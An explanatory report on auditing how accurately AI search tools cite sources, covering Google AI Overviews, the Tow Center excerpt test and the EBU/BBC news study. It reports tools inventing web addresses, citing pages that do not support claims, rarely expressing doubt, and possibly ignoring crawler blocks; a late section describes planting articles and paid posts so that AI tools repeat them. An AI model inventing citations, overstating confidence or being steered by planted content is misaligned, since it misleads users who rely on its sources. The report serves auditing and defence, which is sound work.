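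| Columbia Journalism Review | Whole answer | The tool names the wrong article, publisher or web address | Researchers |
| EBU and BBC | Whole answer | The answer has a "significant" sourcing problem, such as an unsupported claim or no sources at all | Journalists |

The rate of unsupported content can differ fivefold depending on whether an audit counts claims or whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims lacked support, but an overview contains about 13 claims on average, and 58% of the overviews had at least one unsupported claim. Oumi's finding that about half of overviews contain unsupported facts therefore looks much worse than the 11.0% figure but describes a similar level of performance.

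Unsupported claims also cluster in the same overviews. If they were spread at random, only about 22% of overviews would be free of them, but 42% were. An auditor with limited time will therefore learn more by checking a few claims in each of many answers than by checking every claim in a few answers.

An audit's results also depend on how it treats uncited text. *Does the Citation Matter?* found 24,060 statements in its overviews but could score only 12,175 against a cited page. The others had no citation, or the page that might have supported them was unreadable. The medical audit reports uncited factual statements separately, whereas Xu and colleagues would count such a statement as supported if any page cited elsewhere in the overview confirmed it.

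### Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending US searches to Google over 40 days, and 13.7% of them produced an overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the pages its overview cited.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Possible source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| At least one cited page supports the claim | 89.0% | – |
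| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Retriever, generator, or a page that the audit couldn't read |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Generator, or a page that changed later |
| The cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% | Conflicting sources |

The 7.0% figure is the most relevant to the retriever. When a cited page contradicts the claim, the tool probably found text on the right subject and misread it. When no cited page mentions the claim, the supporting page may have been missing from the context, or the model may have had it and failed to cite it.

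The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11.0%, because the audit didn't read videos or social media posts, which made up 14.2% of the citations. If these sources supported every claim marked unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That is too generous, because a claim supported by a video may still contradict another cited page. If the unread sources supported only those claims that no readable page mentioned, the rate would be about 6.7%. Some pages had also changed before the researchers saved them. On climate searches, which were mostly about the weather, only 48.2% of claims had support, largely because the forecasts had been updated.

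Other features of the design could make the rate too low. A claim counted as supported if any page in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. People agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked, but only 20 of those verdicts came from the "explicitly supported" category, which holds 85% of all claims, so a small error rate in that category would change the total considerably.

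The 11.0% also covers only the answers that Google chose to show. Google says it displays an overview when it has high confidence in the overview's quality. If failed searches often lead to no overview, those failures are missing from the audit.

Oumi separately measured accuracy and found that about nine in ten answers were correct. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, even as accuracy improved. The newer model may rely more on memory, add more detail or choose its links differently, but the published answers don't show which of these explains the rise.

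A Google spokesperson called the test flawed because it doesn't reflect what people search for. Another weakness is that the test relied on AI judges. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HallOumi, a checker that Oumi developed, and compared a sample of its verdicts with human verdicts. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people found support where HallOumi had found none. If Oumi's own study used a similarly strict judge, its 56% figure is too high.

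A strict judge can still correctly flag a serious failure. In one case from the medical audit, an overview told a user to keep a child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

### Finding a known news article

The Tow Center's test is the most informative about retrieval because it started from the page that each tool should find. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

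The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer.

Google's search found every article, so the documents existed and the excerpts worked as queries. Failed retrieval could well explain the errors, but the test can't rule out that a model didn't search or misread its results. Blocked crawlers explain only some of the errors. Half the publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, yet Gemini gave a completely correct answer only once. A block also doesn't prove that a tool lacks the text. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, which blocks its crawler and has a paywall. It may have ignored the block or found the text quoted elsewhere.

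The tools date from February 2025, and each query ran only once. Few people use a search tool to identify an excerpt, so the error rate doesn't predict how often ordinary answers are wrong.

### Sources in answers about the news

The EBU and BBC study used more typical questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

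They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with a rate of 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. The average without Gemini is 18%.

In one answer, Gemini attributed remarks about Elon Musk to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The programme was also satire, so a correct link would have supported the quotation, but the programme would still have been an unsuitable source for a serious question.

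Gemini's 72% and the 11.0% for Google's overviews can't be compared directly as measures of reliability, because the journalists rated whole answers and counted missing links as failures. They also asked each assistant to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, which may have led a model to name a broadcaster without finding a suitable page. The study is therefore weak evidence about the retriever, since it counts a missing link, a wrong link and a missing document all as sourcing problems.

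The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including some that individual broadcasters added. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first round of research to 37% in this one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures, which no longer describe current models.

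### Dead links, invented references and real pages that don't help

A cited link can lead to an error page even if the model didn't invent the source. The page may have existed when the tool read it, or the model may have named a real article but given the wrong address.

| What the auditor finds | Likely explanation | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails, but an archive has a copy. | Dead link | Judge support from the archived copy. |
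| The link fails, but the named article exists at another address. | Real source, wrong address | Record a link error, then judge the article. |
| The link fails, and no trace of the source exists. | Probably invented | Treat the claim as unsupported. |
| The page opens but doesn't contain the claim. | Unsupported citation | Search for a page that does. |

Archives miss many pages, so the third verdict also requires a search for the title and author on the publisher's site.

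Across 200 queries in the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. Grok often invented the address even when it had identified the right article. An invented address doesn't show whether the retriever found the article, and a system could prevent this error by citing only addresses it retrieved. DeepSeek attributed 115 of 200 excerpts to the wrong source, which working links would not fix.

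Legal research tools were an early test of whether searching a database would stop language models from inventing references. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The rate combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't measure how often the search missed the relevant law.

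Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, give an auditor more to check. BroBible's *Study* quotes researchers who found that such agents cite more thoroughly than ordinary search tools but still make "large fractions of unsupported claims". Adding sources or length did not reliably improve support. Some models also listed sources that they never cited in the text, which can make a report look better supported than it is, so an auditor should count only sources attached to a claim.

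### Evidence written to be cited

Retrieval can also succeed but return a page that someone wrote so that AI tools would cite it. To test how easily this happens, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles in April 2026 on nine sites that AI search tools often cite and that let ordinary users post. The articles covered a made-up concept, a made-up product and an opinion on an existing topic. Each contained markers, meaning invented phrases or numbers that appeared nowhere else.

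Within seven days, eight of the ten tools had cited an article on the made-up concept. The table counts answers from the day each tool first cited an article.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers with a citation | Answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

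Across all three topics over the full week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. The made-up concept was the easiest case because no other pages competed with the planted ones. The weaker result for the opinion suggests that existing coverage offers some protection, though the topics differed in other ways too. The researchers don't claim that anyone can reliably change an arbitrary answer this way.

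The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In all five paired tests, an article on a frequently cited site appeared in answers before a matching article on a rarely cited one. In one of them, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. The same preference could disadvantage a genuine document published only on a small organisation's website.

Vendors already sell this service. For $14, one placed 13 posts about a fictitious imaging technique on five Chinese sites within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, the assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the invented details. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a network that produces such content, notes that older search spam had to persuade human readers, whereas text written for AI tools can affect an answer without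 anyone visiting the page.

A support check can't detect a planted source, because the claim is on the page. It can catch only what the model adds to the planted page's content. Counting sources doesn't help either, since the 13 posts look like independent confirmation but come from one vendor. Xu and colleagues' audit has a further gap, because the social media and video sites it couldn't read are among the easiest places to publish.

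To detect planted evidence, an auditor has to examine the sources themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for near-identical posts on several sites, accounts that suddenly change subject, and new pages that AI tools cite unusually quickly. They haven't tested how well these signals work, and ordinary marketing can produce the same patterns.

Markers also let website owners see some of what a public tool retrieves, which outsiders can rarely do. The ferry company could add a unique notice number to its refund clause and then ask the tool about refunds. If the number appears in the answer, the clause reached the generator, even if it isn't cited. If the number is absent, the test is inconclusive. For example, Perplexity cited the article on the made-up concept in 37.1% of its answers after the first citation, but none of those answers contained a marker.

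The company could use the same method to measure how quickly a change reaches the tool. For the made-up concept, Doubao cited an article on the first day, while citations from ChatGPT and Wenxin built up on days three to five. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after day 11, but Doubao was still citing the deleted text on day 15.
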